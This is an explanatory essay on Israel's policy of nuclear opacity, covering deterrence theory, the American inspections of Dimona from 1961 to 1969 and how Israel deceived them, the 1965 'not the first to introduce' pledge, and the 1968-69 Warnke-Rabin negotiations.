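# Israel's nuclear opacity: deterrence without open declaration

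## What nuclear opacity is and how an unannounced weapon can deter

Most governments and specialists believe that Israel has had nuclear weapons since the late 1960s, but no Israeli government has confirmed or denied it. When asked, officials say only that Israel will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In 2010 an official of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission told *Haaretz* that "Israel neither adds to nor subtracts from this statement," according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Hebrew word for the policy is *amimut*, translated as "opacity" or "ambiguity".

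Israel's policy seems odd because a weapon deters by frightening somebody, so a state that owns one would seem to gain by showing it. *Baliga and Sjostrom on strategic ambiguity and arms proliferation* (2008), a note on a seminar at Columbia University, describes Israel as a harder case than Iraq or Iran for this reason. Much of the puzzle goes away once we distinguish a few terms that writers on the subject tend to treat as the same.

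### Opacity, secrecy and ambiguity

Deterrence means keeping an adversary from acting by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. Compellence means using a threat to make an adversary do something, or undo something it has already done, and it requires a specific demand. For example, a government is using deterrence when it threatens to devastate its neighbour's capital if the neighbour's tanks cross the border. Once the tanks have crossed, using the same threat to make them leave by Friday is compellence.

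Nuclear opacity means having nuclear weapons that others believe exist, while officially neither confirming nor denying them. It differs from secrecy, in which others do not know about the weapons. A secret weapon cannot prevent a war, though it may win one. Harden (1997) writes in *Israeli Nuclear Weapons and War in the Middle East* that "perfectly concealed nuclear weapons have no deterrent value", alluding to *Dr. Strangelove*, the film in which the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but delays announcing it.

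Opacity also differs from ambiguity, where others are unsure whether a state has the weapons. Iraq in the late 1990s is the standard example. Saddam Hussein had no weapons of mass destruction left, but he refused to clear up the doubt because he thought the truth would embolden his enemies. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, call this attempt "deterrence by doubt". Many writers, including these two, also apply the word "ambiguity" to Israel. This causes much confusion, since few people who matter have doubted for decades that Israel has nuclear weapons.

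A state can also try to deter with a bomb it has not built. *The logic of latent nuclear deterrence* gives the example of a Yugoslav general who warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if attacked. That threat depends on a weapon the state could build later, whereas an opaque state already has the weapon and leaves others to infer that it does.

### The marks of an opaque arsenal

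The historian Avner Cohen and the political scientist Benjamin Frankel described this kind of nuclear power in a 1990 article, "Opaque Nuclear Proliferation". Choi (2017), in *Opaque Nuclear Strategy*, sets out their list of what such a state does and leaves undone:

- It carries out no nuclear test.
- It denies having nuclear weapons.
- It makes no direct nuclear threat against another country.
- It publishes no military doctrine for using them.
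- It does not deploy them.
- It allows no open debate about nuclear policy.
- It keeps the nuclear programme apart from the rest of its policy and from its ordinary armed forces.

The missing test matters most because a first test used to mark a state as a nuclear power. Hymans, in *When Does a State Become a "Nuclear Weapon State"?*, calls it the standard line of demarcation, though analysts have more recently looked at how much fissile material (the plutonium or enriched uranium for a bomb) a state has accumulated. Cohen and Frankel divided the American wartime project into eight steps, from the first reactors to deployment. The fourth was a full-scale test followed by political declarations, and an opaque state stops before that step or omits it. A test shows engineers that the design works and reveals the weapon to the world. According to Cohen (2008), in *Israel*, none of the first five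 nuclear powers considered skipping the test.

Israel fits the list well, except on two points. It declines to say whether it has nuclear weapons, rather than flatly denying it, and Cohen thinks it did deploy them after 1969, though very cautiously. *Israel's NC3 Profile*, a later essay by Cohen (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications), describes a strict rule of keeping the nuclear parts physically separate from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them, so whether the weapons are "deployed" may depend on what one counts as deployment. Israel fits almost perfectly on open debate, because military censors let newspapers discuss the country's nuclear weapons only if they attribute everything to "foreign sources".

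Harden objects that the list combines three separate matters: how well a state hides its programme, what it declares, and how close to ready it keeps its weapons. The objection is fair, because a state could hide its programme badly and still declare nothing, a description that fits Israel rather well. For deterrence, the useful features of opacity are those an adversary can observe, namely no test, no admission, no open threat and no published doctrine. The adversary has to guess whether the bombs are assembled.

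Specialists count Israel as the sixth state to have built nuclear weapons, using plutonium from the research centre near Dimona in the Negev desert. *Wrestling With Nuclear Opacity*, by Ramberg, cites published estimates gathered by Cohen that put the stockpile at anywhere from 60 to more than 400 bombs. Press reports describe the Jericho II, a ballistic missile with a range of about 1,500 miles that entered service around the early 1990s. By 2000 Israel had also received three German-built Dolphin submarines, which most analysts presume carry nuclear weapons meant to survive a first strike on the country. Cohen doubts that Israel ever produced and deployed tactical weapons, which are smaller and intended for the battlefield.

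### What an adversary has to weigh

A very simple model shows how a weapon of this sort can deter. An adversary is considering an attack that would bring it a gain G. It believes with probability p that the other side has the bomb. If the bomb exists, there is some chance q that the other side would use it in reply to this particular attack, and if that happened the adversary would suffer a loss L. It attacks if

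G > p × q × L

In these terms, secrecy means p is near zero, ambiguity means p is somewhere in the middle, and opacity means p is close to one even though nobody has announced a weapon.

An adversary might consider an invasion that threatens the other state's existence. The numbers here and below are invented for illustration. If the gain G is 10, the belief p is 0.9, the chance of nuclear use q is 0.05 and the loss L is 1,000, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 45. This is far more than 10, so the adversary does not invade. If the other state declares its arsenal and p rises to 1, the expected loss rises to 50, but the decision stays the same. The invasion would begin to look worthwhile only if p fell below 0.2, so even real ambiguity can protect a country against the worst attacks.

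A limited strike, say a few rockets at an airbase, gains the adversary only 2, but hardly anyone would answer it with a nuclear weapon, so we can set q at 0.001. The expected loss is then 0.9, or 1.0 if the arsenal is declared. Both are less than 2, so the attack goes ahead either way. Even certainty that the bomb exists would not stop it, because the adversary doubts that the bomb would be used.

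So once p is high, declaring the weapon adds little to the expected loss unless it also changes q. Raising p from 0.9 to 1 increases the expected loss by a ninth, while q differs by a factor of fifty between the two examples.

A declaration might change q, because a state that admits to its weapons can publish the circumstances in which it would use them, exercise its forces openly and stake its reputation on the threat. According to Cohen, Israeli planners worried in the 1960s about how to deter with a bomb that Israel could never acknowledge. They also concluded that using one without an explicit warning would be politically impossible, so a "demonstration" explosion would have to come before any real use. They drew up four situations that might justify going beyond a demonstration: a successful Arab advance into populated areas inside Israel's post-1949 borders; the destruction of Israel's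 air force; devastating air attacks or chemical or biological attacks on cities; and a nuclear attack. Because none of this was public, an adversary had to guess at what point q would begin to rise.

An adversary could probably guess fairly well when Israel would use its weapons. Cohen thinks the Israeli bomb is credible only against threats to the state's existence, and that both sides know this. Its credibility depends on what is at stake, and a public declaration would not change that much. If an Israeli prime minister announced that border raids would meet a nuclear reply, few would believe it. Harden points out, however, that a state that stays silent shows it would rather not reveal its weapons, and a bold adversary might exploit this by creating a crisis that forces it to do so.

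The formula ignores conventional retaliation, which is the main deterrent to small attacks, and treats the adversary as a single, calculating decision-maker. It also holds G fixed, even though openly declaring the weapon may do harm by giving a rival new reasons to attack or to build its own bomb.

### Known and acknowledged

Cohen (1995) wrote in *The Nuclear Equation in a New Middle East* that the Arab world was by then convinced that Israel was a full nuclear power, "whether or not it acknowledges it". If almost everybody already believes the arsenal exists, it may seem strange that acknowledging it would matter, or that Israel does not do so.

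Part of the answer lies in what game theorists and philosophers call common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on without end. Everyone can privately believe something without it being common knowledge. Suppose two governments have each learned from their own spies that a neighbour has the bomb, but neither knows what the other has learned. Each would join a protest or an embargo if the other did, but neither acts because it can't count on the other. If the neighbour announced the bomb on television, each government would know that the other knew too.

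That account fits the early years of a nuclear programme better than it fits Israel today. After decades of books and newspaper reports, there can be little doubt about who knows what. But as long as no government has officially acknowledged the arsenal, other governments can leave the matter alone without seeming to approve of it. An official acknowledgement would force them to respond.

An announcement obliges different governments to respond in different ways. Harden recounts that Egypt's president Gamal Abdel Nasser had publicly declared that an Israeli nuclear capability would justify a preventive attack. If Israel had announced one, he would have had to act on that threat or be seen not to. A government that has promised to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons has to explain why it still sells arms to a country that admits to having them. Choi counts an American law cutting off aid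 among the main reasons Pakistan kept its programme vague for so long. Baliga and Sjöström quote a North Korean vice foreign minister who expressed a similar concern to visiting American scientists. He told them that if they went home and reported that the North already had nuclear weapons, "this may cause the U.S. to act against us". He was worried about their report rather than what American intelligence believed.

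There is some evidence that the distinction between a known arsenal and an acknowledged one can survive a major disclosure. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave a British newspaper a detailed account of the plant, which almost certainly strengthened belief in the arsenal. Yet Cohen finds that the official Arab response was restrained and that Norway's was the only Western government to make a political issue of it. Norway had sold Israel heavy water for the reactor, and its government was under pressure from the opposition. The episode shows that much could become known about the arsenal while few governments felt bound to act, though it does not prove that an Israeli announcement would have caused a strong reaction, since Israel has never made one.

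Cohen has called the arrangement a "helpful fiction" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Amimut*, 2011), but his 2010 book *The Worst-Kept Secret* argues that it has outlived its usefulness and is hard to reconcile with democracy at home and growing expectations of openness abroad.

### Baliga and Sjöström's model

Acknowledging a weapon may also reveal something about its owner. The economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström developed a formal model of this idea. The model's best-known result is that hiding the truth about weapons can reduce the number of countries that build them.

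A big power, A, has advanced weapons, and everyone knows it. A small power, B, starts without any. Each leader privately knows something about himself. A's leader knows how much he would gain from attacking, an amount the authors call *a*, which is negative if he would rather not. B's leader knows whether he is "normal" or what the authors call "crazy". The crazy leader is perfectly rational, but he might share the weapons with terrorists, so A suffers more if he keeps them. Events then run in this order:

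1. A may send B a message, which costs nothing and binds nobody.
2. B decides whether to invest in weapons. Investment costs *k* and succeeds with a probability below one.
3. B learns privately whether it has succeeded.
4. B accepts or refuses inspectors, who never make mistakes.
5. A decides whether to attack.

If A attacks and B turns out to be armed, A suffers a loss *c*. If A leaves an armed B alone, A suffers some harm *d*, which is larger when B is crazy. Attacking an armed B therefore brings *a* − *c* and leaving it alone brings −*d*, so A attacks when *a* is greater than *c* − *d*. A's possible leaders fall into three kinds. A dove has a negative *a* and would not attack even an unarmed B. A hawk has so much to gain that he attacks whether or not B is armed, as long as he has learned nothing new about B's character. An opportunist, whose *a* lies between theirs, attacks an unarmed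 B and leaves an armed one alone. Weapons deter only the opportunist, and only he has any use for inspections.

The results depend on three assumptions. First, the cost *c* lies between the average harm and the harm from a crazy B, so attacking an armed B is worthwhile if B is known to be crazy, but not if its type is unknown. Second, inspections are cheap. Third, arming is cheap enough relative to its benefits that a normal B would arm if it could not hide whether it had weapons.

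Suppose first that everything comes out. Any A who is not a dove attacks an unarmed B, so B has every reason to arm, and the normal B invests for certain. (The crazy B invests in every equilibrium, meaning every stable pattern in which neither side could do better by changing its own behaviour.)

Now suppose that B always refuses inspectors and A expects this. A cannot tell whether B is armed, so opportunists with little to gain hold back. This gives B some protection even if it has not invested in weapons, which weakens its reason to invest. But some reason remains, because if A were sure that a normal B never armed, it would have little doubt left to deter it. Over a range of costs, these two effects balance when the normal B invests only some of the time. The cost of investing then equals the chance of success, times what the weapons would save B in a war, times the chance of being attacked.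 With invented numbers, if investing costs 2, succeeds half the time and would save B 8, A attacks with probability 0.5.

Once B has weapons, it could scare off opportunists by calling in inspectors, but it keeps quiet for fear that A will think its leader is crazy. A crazy leader values the weapons more in peacetime, so he has more to gain from a disclosure that wards off an attack. If B unexpectedly reveals its weapons, A can reasonably suspect that the leader is crazy, which makes an attack more attractive.

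Who gains from ambiguity depends mainly on the cost of arming. When the cost is fairly high, though still low enough for the third assumption to hold, ambiguity reduces the risk of proliferation so much that every type of A prefers it. When the cost is low, B will probably arm anyway, and at least some opportunists would rather know whether it has. Ambiguity protects B when it is unarmed, but when B is armed, some of the tougher opportunists will attack it by mistake, who would have held back had they known. A can also use its free message to ask for inspections. In that version, the middling opportunists demand inspections, which pushes B to arm, while hawks and doves both send conciliatory messages. This pattern breaks down if there are too many hawks relative to doves, because B then stops believing such messages.

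Baliga and Sjöström mention Israel in their introduction, but their central result does not fit it well. In their model, A does not know whether B is armed, and B can use that doubt as a substitute for weapons. Israel built the weapons, and its neighbours have believed in them since about 1970. The result applies better to a state whose programme is unfinished or imaginary. The armed B's reason for silence does apply to Israel, because revealing a weapon is an act, and others will read intentions into it even when they already know about the weapon. Baliga and Sjöström also leave out prestige, the pleasure of being seen to have the bomb, and they grant that the silence would break down if prestige mattered enough.

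The model in *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* may come closer to Israel's early position. In it, a nation faces one rival that would attack if the nation looked weak and another that would strike first if the nation seemed to be growing stronger. Any clear statement provokes one of them, so under some conditions vagueness is the nation's best option. This strategy also requires the rivals to be truly uncertain, and it becomes less effective as their intelligence services improve.

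### Why compellence needs more disclosure

Deterrence can work without a declaration partly because the adversary only has to keep refraining from attack. It does not have to admit that it considered attacking, or that a bomb it does not officially know about dissuaded it. The owner does not have to say what it is protecting, since a state's wish to survive is obvious.

Compellence has none of these advantages. The target has to learn what it must do, by when, and what will happen if it refuses, and it is hard for a state to make that threat clear while declining to say whether it has the means to carry it out. The target must then give something up publicly. Its leaders will want to justify the concession to their own public, and a weapon that their neighbour has never mentioned is a poor justification.

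The formula supports the same conclusion. A government under a compellent threat compares what it would lose by giving in with p × q × L, but q is now the chance that the other side would use a nuclear weapon merely because its demand was not met. For most demands that chance is tiny. To raise it, the threatening state has to do something costly or hard to reverse. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) analyses mobilisation as doing both, since a state that calls up its army pays for it whatever happens and, being better prepared, also becomes more willing to fight. The nuclear equivalents would be a test, an alert that outsiders can see or an explicit ultimatum, all of which are inconsistent with the marks of an opaque arsenal. Israel's 1969 understanding with the United States, as Cohen describes it, committed Israel not to test, not to advertise its capability and not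 to threaten anybody, which rules out nearly all such steps.

A government can partly overcome the difficulty of deterring with an unannounced weapon by privately letting another government know about it. It can do this through an envoy, or through preparations that only a good intelligence service would notice, while admitting nothing in public. Cohen believes that Israeli leaders found such "nuclear dispositions" useful for persuading friends as well as deterring enemies. A friend is in some ways easier to influence, since it may already want to help and can do so without telling anyone why.

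## Dimona and the American inspections, 1958 to 1968

In its first years Israel's nuclear project was secret, and Israel most wanted to hide it from the United States, a friendly government that opposed the spread of nuclear weapons and could put pressure on the countries supplying the project. Cohen and Burr (2015), in *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project*, think such pressure might have ended the project if American officials had found out about it two years earlier, or perhaps even one. William Burr works at the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that gets government records declassified, and he and Avner Cohen have published many of the American documents on Dimona.

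### French help and the cover stories

David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, began looking into a nuclear programme in 1955. He gave the job to Shimon Peres, the 32-year-old director general of the defence ministry, who thought Israel should buy as much as it could abroad. By 1958 Peres had a plan. France would supply a large reactor and Norway would sell the heavy water to run it. The United States would provide a small research reactor at Soreq, which would also camouflage the French one. Israel had earlier asked the Americans about a larger reactor, but lost interest when they insisted on strict safeguards, which are checks that no material is diverted to weapons.

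Peres signed the deal with France in October 1957, a year after the two countries had fought Egypt together in the Suez campaign. The project included a separation plant, also called a reprocessing plant, which was so sensitive that few people in either country knew of it. A reactor makes plutonium inside its uranium fuel, and a separation plant extracts it chemically so that it can be used in a bomb. *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025) describes the plant at Dimona as six storeys deep and entirely underground. The French company Saint-Gobain built it under a separate contract, and continued working after President Charles de Gaulle ended his government's part in the project in 1960.

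American officials missed several clues. In April 1958 the head of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission mentioned plans for an "experimental" reactor to an American diplomat, and analysts assumed he meant Soreq. A year later Norway's foreign ministry told an American official about the heavy water, but the memo never got above the middle levels of the State Department. The embassy in Tel Aviv seems to have first heard of the Dimona reactor in the summer of 1960, from an employee of the company that had installed the reactor at Soreq.

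In September 1960 the American ambassador, Ogden Reid, flew near the site in a helicopter, and somebody on board asked what was being built. Their host, an Israeli treasury official named Addy Cohen, replied, "Why, that's a textile plant." There was a textile plant near Dimona. After the reactor became public knowledge in December, he told the Americans "that was our story at the time", admitted that Israel had been "misbehaving", and defended the reactor as a deterrent against Israel's Arab neighbours. In 2015, aged 87, he told the historians Avner Cohen and William Burr that he had made up the answer on the spot. Israelis had given a different account to Henry Gomberg, a visiting American professor of nuclear engineering, describing the site as an agricultural experiment station.

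Gomberg didn't believe it, and photographs by military attachés showed a reactor dome. On 8 December 1960 American intelligence agencies concluded that "plutonium production for weapons is at least one major purpose" of the site. The secretary of state showed the photographs to Israel's ambassador the next day, and within about a week newspapers had reported the story. On 21 December Ben-Gurion told the Knesset, Israel's parliament, that Israel was building a research reactor in the Negev "exclusively for peaceful purposes".

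Ben-Gurion no longer misrepresented what the building was, but he gave a false account of its purpose. This account was much harder to disprove, since no photograph could show what Israel meant to do with the plutonium. Eisenhower's advisers didn't trust it, but the president had a month left in office and didn't want a quarrel. His officials mostly asked questions and urged Israel to admit visitors.

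### Kennedy's demand for two visits a year

John F. Kennedy treated a visit to Dimona as a condition for normal relations. Two scientists from the US Atomic Energy Commission went in May 1961 and came back "satisfied that nothing was concealed from them" (Cohen and Burr, *Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem*). Kennedy and Ben-Gurion met in New York at the end of the month. Ben-Gurion said that Israel needed cheap energy, above all to solve its water shortage, an answer he had planned, according to Geronik (2018). But the Israeli record also has him telling Kennedy that the purposes were peaceful "for the time being" and that the future did not depend on Israel. The American note-taker, who complained that Ben-Gurion spoke fast and in a low voice, thought he heard him say that there was "no intention to develop weapons capacity now", but those words do not appear in the final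 American version.

The second visit, in September 1962, lasted about 45 minutes. Two American scientists who had been inspecting Soreq were returning from a trip to the Dead Sea when their hosts "spontaneously" offered to show them Dimona. Their official host, the physicist Yuval Ne'eman, later called it a trick to relieve the pressure for a proper visit.

In January 1963 American analysts estimated that Dimona, at full power, could make enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year. Kennedy then asked for inspections every six months, because his officials thought an inspector who came once a year could miss an entire load of fuel. They expected the operators to change the fuel about every two years if Dimona was only a research reactor, but about every six months if they were trying to make weapons-grade plutonium.

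The National Security Archive (2019) has published the letters that followed. Ben-Gurion wrote mostly about the threat from Arab states rather than Dimona. On 26 April he wrote about a new Arab federation that had called for "the liberation of Palestine", and proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union jointly guarantee borders in the region. On 12 May he sent nine pages comparing Egypt's president Nasser with Hitler, against the advice of one of his diplomats, who thought the letter looked "sick". The archive suggests that he was explaining to Kennedy why Israel needed a nuclear deterrent without saying that it was building one. If so, this was an early example of the private signalling that Israeli leaders later used with friendly governments.

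Kennedy kept pressing Ben-Gurion, warning that American support for Israel could be "seriously jeopardized" if Washington could not get reliable information about Dimona. Ben-Gurion offered annual visits, starting around the turn of the year. Kennedy replied in mid-June with a letter setting out a detailed timetable, but Ben-Gurion resigned before the American ambassador, Walworth Barbour, could deliver it. Some of Ben-Gurion's colleagues believed the pressure over Dimona had contributed to his resignation, while others, including a senior aide, thought it had played little part.

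His successor, Levi Eshkol, received almost the same letter within days of taking office. Eshkol told Barbour that its tone surprised him, and asked how Washington would react if Israel one day proposed to "consult in advance" about starting a nuclear weapons programme. Barbour had no answer. After seven weeks of argument among his advisers, Eshkol agreed in principle to regular visits but did not commit to two a year. George Ball, the under secretary of state, suggested that Kennedy reply as if Eshkol had agreed to everything. Robert Komer, a Middle East expert on the White House staff, later recalled that "we decided to act as if he had agreed", and Kennedy's next letter treated "regular visits" as settled.

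### What the visitors saw

The Americans never got the visits every six months that they wanted. They made two early trips and then went once a year from 1964 to 1969, for a total of eight visits, though one account mentions nine teams. President Nixon ended the visits in 1969.

Three American scientists spent about eleven hours at Dimona in January 1964. Their hosts showed them an empty space about fifty feet square and said it was for a small pilot separation plant, delayed by rising costs. Israel was building the real plant underground. Before each visit, the staff spent weeks preparing the site. Workers built false walls around the elevators down to the plant, according to Bunk's *How Israel Deceived the United States About Its Nuclear Weapons Program*. The article quotes the journalist Seymour Hersh, who described in a 1991 book a fake control room where instruments appeared to show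 the reactor running at its declared 24 megawatts. Technicians practised there to avoid making mistakes in front of the Americans. No Israeli government has published its own account, but Israeli papers made public by accident show Eshkol telling colleagues how afraid he was that the visitors would find the plant and expose him as a liar.

For the 1965 visit, the State Department asked for at least two days on site, full access to the operating records, independent measurements of what the reactor had produced, and the right to check where any plutonium had gone. These terms were close to what international inspectors would later require elsewhere. Eshkol rejected them, insisting that the team were "invited guests of Israel". The Americans came anyway, for about ten hours on one day. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel, the United States, and the Dimona Inspections, 1964-65* (2020) describes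 how the team's findings puzzled most senior officials in Washington. Dimona seemed half idle, with low morale and no approved research budget, though this impression may have been part of Israel's deception. Some officials wondered whether the programme was a bluff to frighten the Arabs, or whether Israel had moved its weapons work to France.

Israel began making weapons-grade plutonium in 1966. That year's American inspection team conceded a "bare possibility" that the reactor had produced about three kilograms of plutonium since the previous visit, and recommended watching the whole country for a hidden plant. In February 1967, Israeli sources told the American embassy that a separation plant at Dimona was finished or nearly so, and that Israel could be six to eight weeks from a bomb. *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024) reports that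 State Department analysts found parts of this "plausible" and wanted the next team to look into it. Nobody has established whether the team that arrived in April knew of the warning. Its preliminary report stated, "There is no irradiated fuel reprocessing plant in existence or under construction". Within about six weeks, as war approached, Israel was assembling its first nuclear devices.

The scientists don't deserve all the blame for this. An Atomic Energy Commission official had warned in 1963 that visits of this kind could not show that Dimona's material was free of military use, and the 1964 team wrote that even a much more intrusive inspection would not prove it. A short guided tour is weak evidence. Suppose, hypothetically, that an analyst thinks a hidden plant is as likely to exist as not, and that a tour would miss one 80% of the time. After a clean report, the analyst should still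 put the chance of a hidden plant at about 44%. Eight clean reports would bring it down to about 14%, but only if each tour had a fresh chance of finding the plant. When the hosts use the same false walls every year, repeated tours add very little evidence.

The CIA doubted the scientists' conclusions from 1961 onwards. The White House accepted them, mainly because Kennedy had fought so hard to get his scientists into Dimona that he could hardly reject their findings, according to Cohen's *Israel and the Evolution of U.S. Nonproliferation Policy* (1998). A clean report also spared him a confrontation. Washington then began vouching for Dimona to other governments. It wanted to reassure Nasser with the results, and in March 1965 it assured France that Israel was not making nuclear weapons (telegram in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*). These assurances made any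 later discovery of a weapons program more embarrassing for the United States as well as for Israel.

American officials seem to have wanted to find out what Israel was doing at Dimona, but not enough to refuse a visit on terms they knew were inadequate. When Eshkol asked in 1964 to put off the next visit for a year, officials in Washington called his reasons "flimsy", worried about what Israel might do in the meantime and made him accept an earlier date. But they may not have used everything they already knew. An intelligence committee had reported in December 1960 that Dimona would include a separation plant, yet in the later estimates that are now public, analysts treated the plant as something Israel had not yet decided on. Cohen and Burr cannot explain why the finding disappeared. American officials also had little to threaten Israel with except the whole relationship, because Israel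 had broken no treaty and the NPT did not yet exist. Kennedy did make that threat, and it got his scientists into Dimona, but nobody repeated it to get them the operating records.

### The promise not to be first

Israel tried to convince Washington that Dimona was harmless, but hoped that Egypt would be less sure. Ben-Gurion told Barbour in May 1963 that Israel benefited if Arab governments were "worried rather than reassured". Eshkol took the same position and refused for months to let the Americans tell Nasser what their scientists had found. Peres originated this idea of deterrence by uncertainty. In the simple model above, Israel wanted *p*, the believed probability that it had or would soon have a bomb, to be close to zero in Washington and much higher in Cairo.

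President Lyndon Johnson thought this was dangerous. He wrote to Eshkol in March 1964 that any deterrent value was "trivial" compared with the risk that a frightened Nasser would speed up his arms programme or attack first. Komer thought that "to appear to be going nuclear without really doing so is to invite trouble". Eshkol gave way during a visit to Washington that June, over Peres's objections. No one has found a record of the message that Johnson was then free to send.

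By then Peres had already given Israel the statement it needed to suit both audiences. On 2 April 1963 he was at the White House to see Myer Feldman, an adviser, when Kennedy met him in the corridor, apparently by arrangement with Feldman. Kennedy took him into the Oval Office and asked about Israel's nuclear work. Peres promised that Israel would not "introduce" nuclear weapons to the region, and added that it would certainly not be the first to do so. Years later he explained that he had improvised, trying to avoid both giving away a secret and lying outright. Feldman understood him to have made a much broader promise, that Israel "would not do anything in this field" unless other countries in the area did.

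The sentence became a written commitment two years later. The Johnson administration wanted to sell tanks to Jordan, to stop it from buying Soviet ones, and needed Israel to tolerate the sale. Komer helped negotiate a secret memorandum of understanding with Eshkol, concluded on 10 March 1965. In the text reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, the Israeli government reaffirms that it "will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Arab-Israel area". The United States recognised the importance of "an effective Israel deterrent capacity" and promised Israel at least as many tanks as Jordan was getting, of the same quality, and the chance to buy some combat aircraft. Cohen describes the arrangement as weapons in return for the pledge, although the arms clauses are at least as closely tied to the sale to Jordan.

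Israel gave up very little by signing the memorandum, which does not mention Dimona, plutonium or inspections and does not forbid Israel to design or build a weapon. The pledge lapses if another state introduces nuclear weapons first. It also leaves "introduce" undefined, and the two governments were arguing about the word before the end of the decade. It could mean possessing a bomb, testing one or announcing it. Israel's clearest commitment was not to test or declare a bomb before any neighbour had one, since doing so would break the pledge on any of these readings.

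The formula also had an advantage over Ben-Gurion's statement to the Knesset. He had made a claim of fact, which became untenable once Dimona was producing plutonium for bombs. The formula is a promise about the future and doesn't state what Israel has, so an Israeli official could repeat it unchanged in 1963, when Israel had no weapon, and in 1970, when it had several.

### Stumbling or design

The title of Avner Cohen's article from the winter of 1994-95, "Stumbling Into Opacity", suggests that nobody planned this convenient outcome. The National Security Archive's *Related Publications* lists the article among his work on the Kennedy years. Two answers to unexpected questions support his view. Addy Cohen made up the textile plant story in a helicopter, and Peres made up the formula in the Oval Office.

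A fair amount of evidence counts against this. Israel's suppliers included a separation plant in the plans from the beginning, and Israeli leaders organised a long deception to hide it. Ben-Gurion went to New York in 1961 with a prepared answer and was careful to add "for the time being". Peres may also have improvised less than he remembered. According to the Israeli journalist Moshe Zak, Ben-Gurion had already used similar language in closed meetings with newspaper editors.

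Most of this evidence shows that Israel planned secrecy rather than opacity. Opacity depends on other states believing that the bomb exists, but Israel kept the United States from believing in it by hiding the plant from American scientists. Deterrence by uncertainty is closer to opacity, but it still differs because Peres wanted Nasser to be unsure about the bomb.

In *Avner Cohen's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Cohen attributes Israel's opacity to more than accident. Israel's leaders were determined to have the technology because of the Holocaust, but were much less sure that they wanted to be a nuclear power. Some Israelis argued that a monopoly could not last, and that once both sides had the bomb, a small country would be far worse off because a single bomb on Tel Aviv could destroy it. People who disagreed about this could still agree to keep building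 and announce nothing. This explanation seems right as far as it goes, though Israel keeps the relevant archives sealed, and the minutes of those arguments could change the picture. Israeli planning alone could not have produced the finished policy, which also required an American president willing to stop asking about the program.

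## The Nixon-Meir understanding of 1969

Eshkol's written pledge of 1965 left the word "introduce" undefined, and for three years neither government had much reason to define it. That changed in 1968, when the NPT opened for signature and Israel had to give up nuclear weapons in writing or explain why it would not. Israel also wanted to buy fifty F-4 Phantoms, an advanced American fighter-bomber, and officials in the State and Defense departments planned to make Israel's signature on the treaty a condition of the sale.

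### What it means to introduce a weapon

Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, negotiated with Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's ambassador in Washington and a future prime minister, and gave him a draft agreement on 5 November 1968. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Rabin read it and restated the conditions in his own words: Israel would not test or deploy strategic missiles, would not acquire nuclear weapons, would ratify the NPT and would allow American inspections. When he asked whether Israel would get no Phantoms without these conditions, Warnke replied, "That would be my recommendation."

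Three days later Rabin read out a prepared refusal. He said Israel had not come to "mortgage the sovereignty of the State of Israel, not even for 50 Phantoms". He particularly disliked the word "inspect", because the Americans who went to Dimona were officially guests. Warnke offered to write "visit" instead. Rabin answered that the two countries already had an agreement about visits, and Warnke pointed out that it didn't cover the sites where Israel was making missiles. In the record the State Department later published, the note-taker added "nervous laughter from Israelis".

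Israeli representatives then appealed to the White House, and within days the secretary of defense told Warnke to drop the draft. Warnke used the next session, on 12 November, to ask what Israel's pledge meant. The National Security Archive's *The Battle over the NPT*, a guide to the minutes, calls the discussion "Talmudic-like". Rabin held that a country introduces nuclear weapons when it has tested one and made its possession public. Warnke thought physical possession was enough, and noted that the United States had never tested the Hiroshima bomb before using it.

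Rabin had not admitted anything, but Warnke later told Avner Cohen that this definition made him realise Israel already had the bomb (Cohen and Burr, 2006, *Israel crosses the threshold*). The CIA had told President Johnson much the same that summer, but apparently nobody had told Warnke or the secretary of state.

Rabin also told the Americans that month that "there must be public acknowledgment" of nuclear weapons, because their purpose was to deter. On this view, an untested, unannounced bomb is hardly a weapon, so his definition of "introduce" was more than a legal evasion. It also meant that Israel could not deter anyone without breaking its pledge. Israel has nevertheless relied on an unannounced bomb ever since, so either Rabin made the argument only to win the debate or his government later changed its mind about what deterrence requires.

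Rabin and Warnke gave up on a joint document and exchanged letters, so that neither had to accept the other's terms. In his letter of 22 November, Rabin repeated the old pledge and promised not to use American aircraft to carry nuclear weapons. Warnke replied five days later that "physical possession and control of nuclear arms" would count as introducing them. In a last telephone call Rabin worried that readers might take this for Israel's view as well, and Warnke agreed to change a sentence.

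The National Security Archive judges that Israel won this round, and Israel did get the planes without signing the treaty. But Warnke had also written that a breach of the pledge would be one of the "unusual and compelling circumstances" in which the United States could cancel the sale. The next president could have used the American definition to hold up deliveries.

### NSSM 40

Warnke stayed on for a few weeks after Richard Nixon took office in January 1969. On 15 February he sent the new secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, a memo urging "another serious, concerted, and sustained effort" to stop Israel's work on missiles and nuclear weapons. He wanted to begin with a formal approach from the president and expected to need heavy pressure. *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969 that Israeli Nuclear Program is...* (Burr and Cohen, 2014) describes how Laird, his deputy David Packard, and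 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff took up the idea.

Laird asked for a small meeting of senior officials. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered a study instead, which gave him control of the discussion. His order, National Security Study Memorandum 40 (NSSM 40), was dated 11 April 1969. He left out the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the Atomic Energy Commission, which would normally have taken part.

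Kissinger suggested that the agencies consider three situations: the present; one in which the United States but not the Arabs knew that Israel had completed a nuclear device; and one in which both knew that Israel was ready to deploy. So from the beginning he treated who knew about the bomb as a separate question from whether Israel had it.

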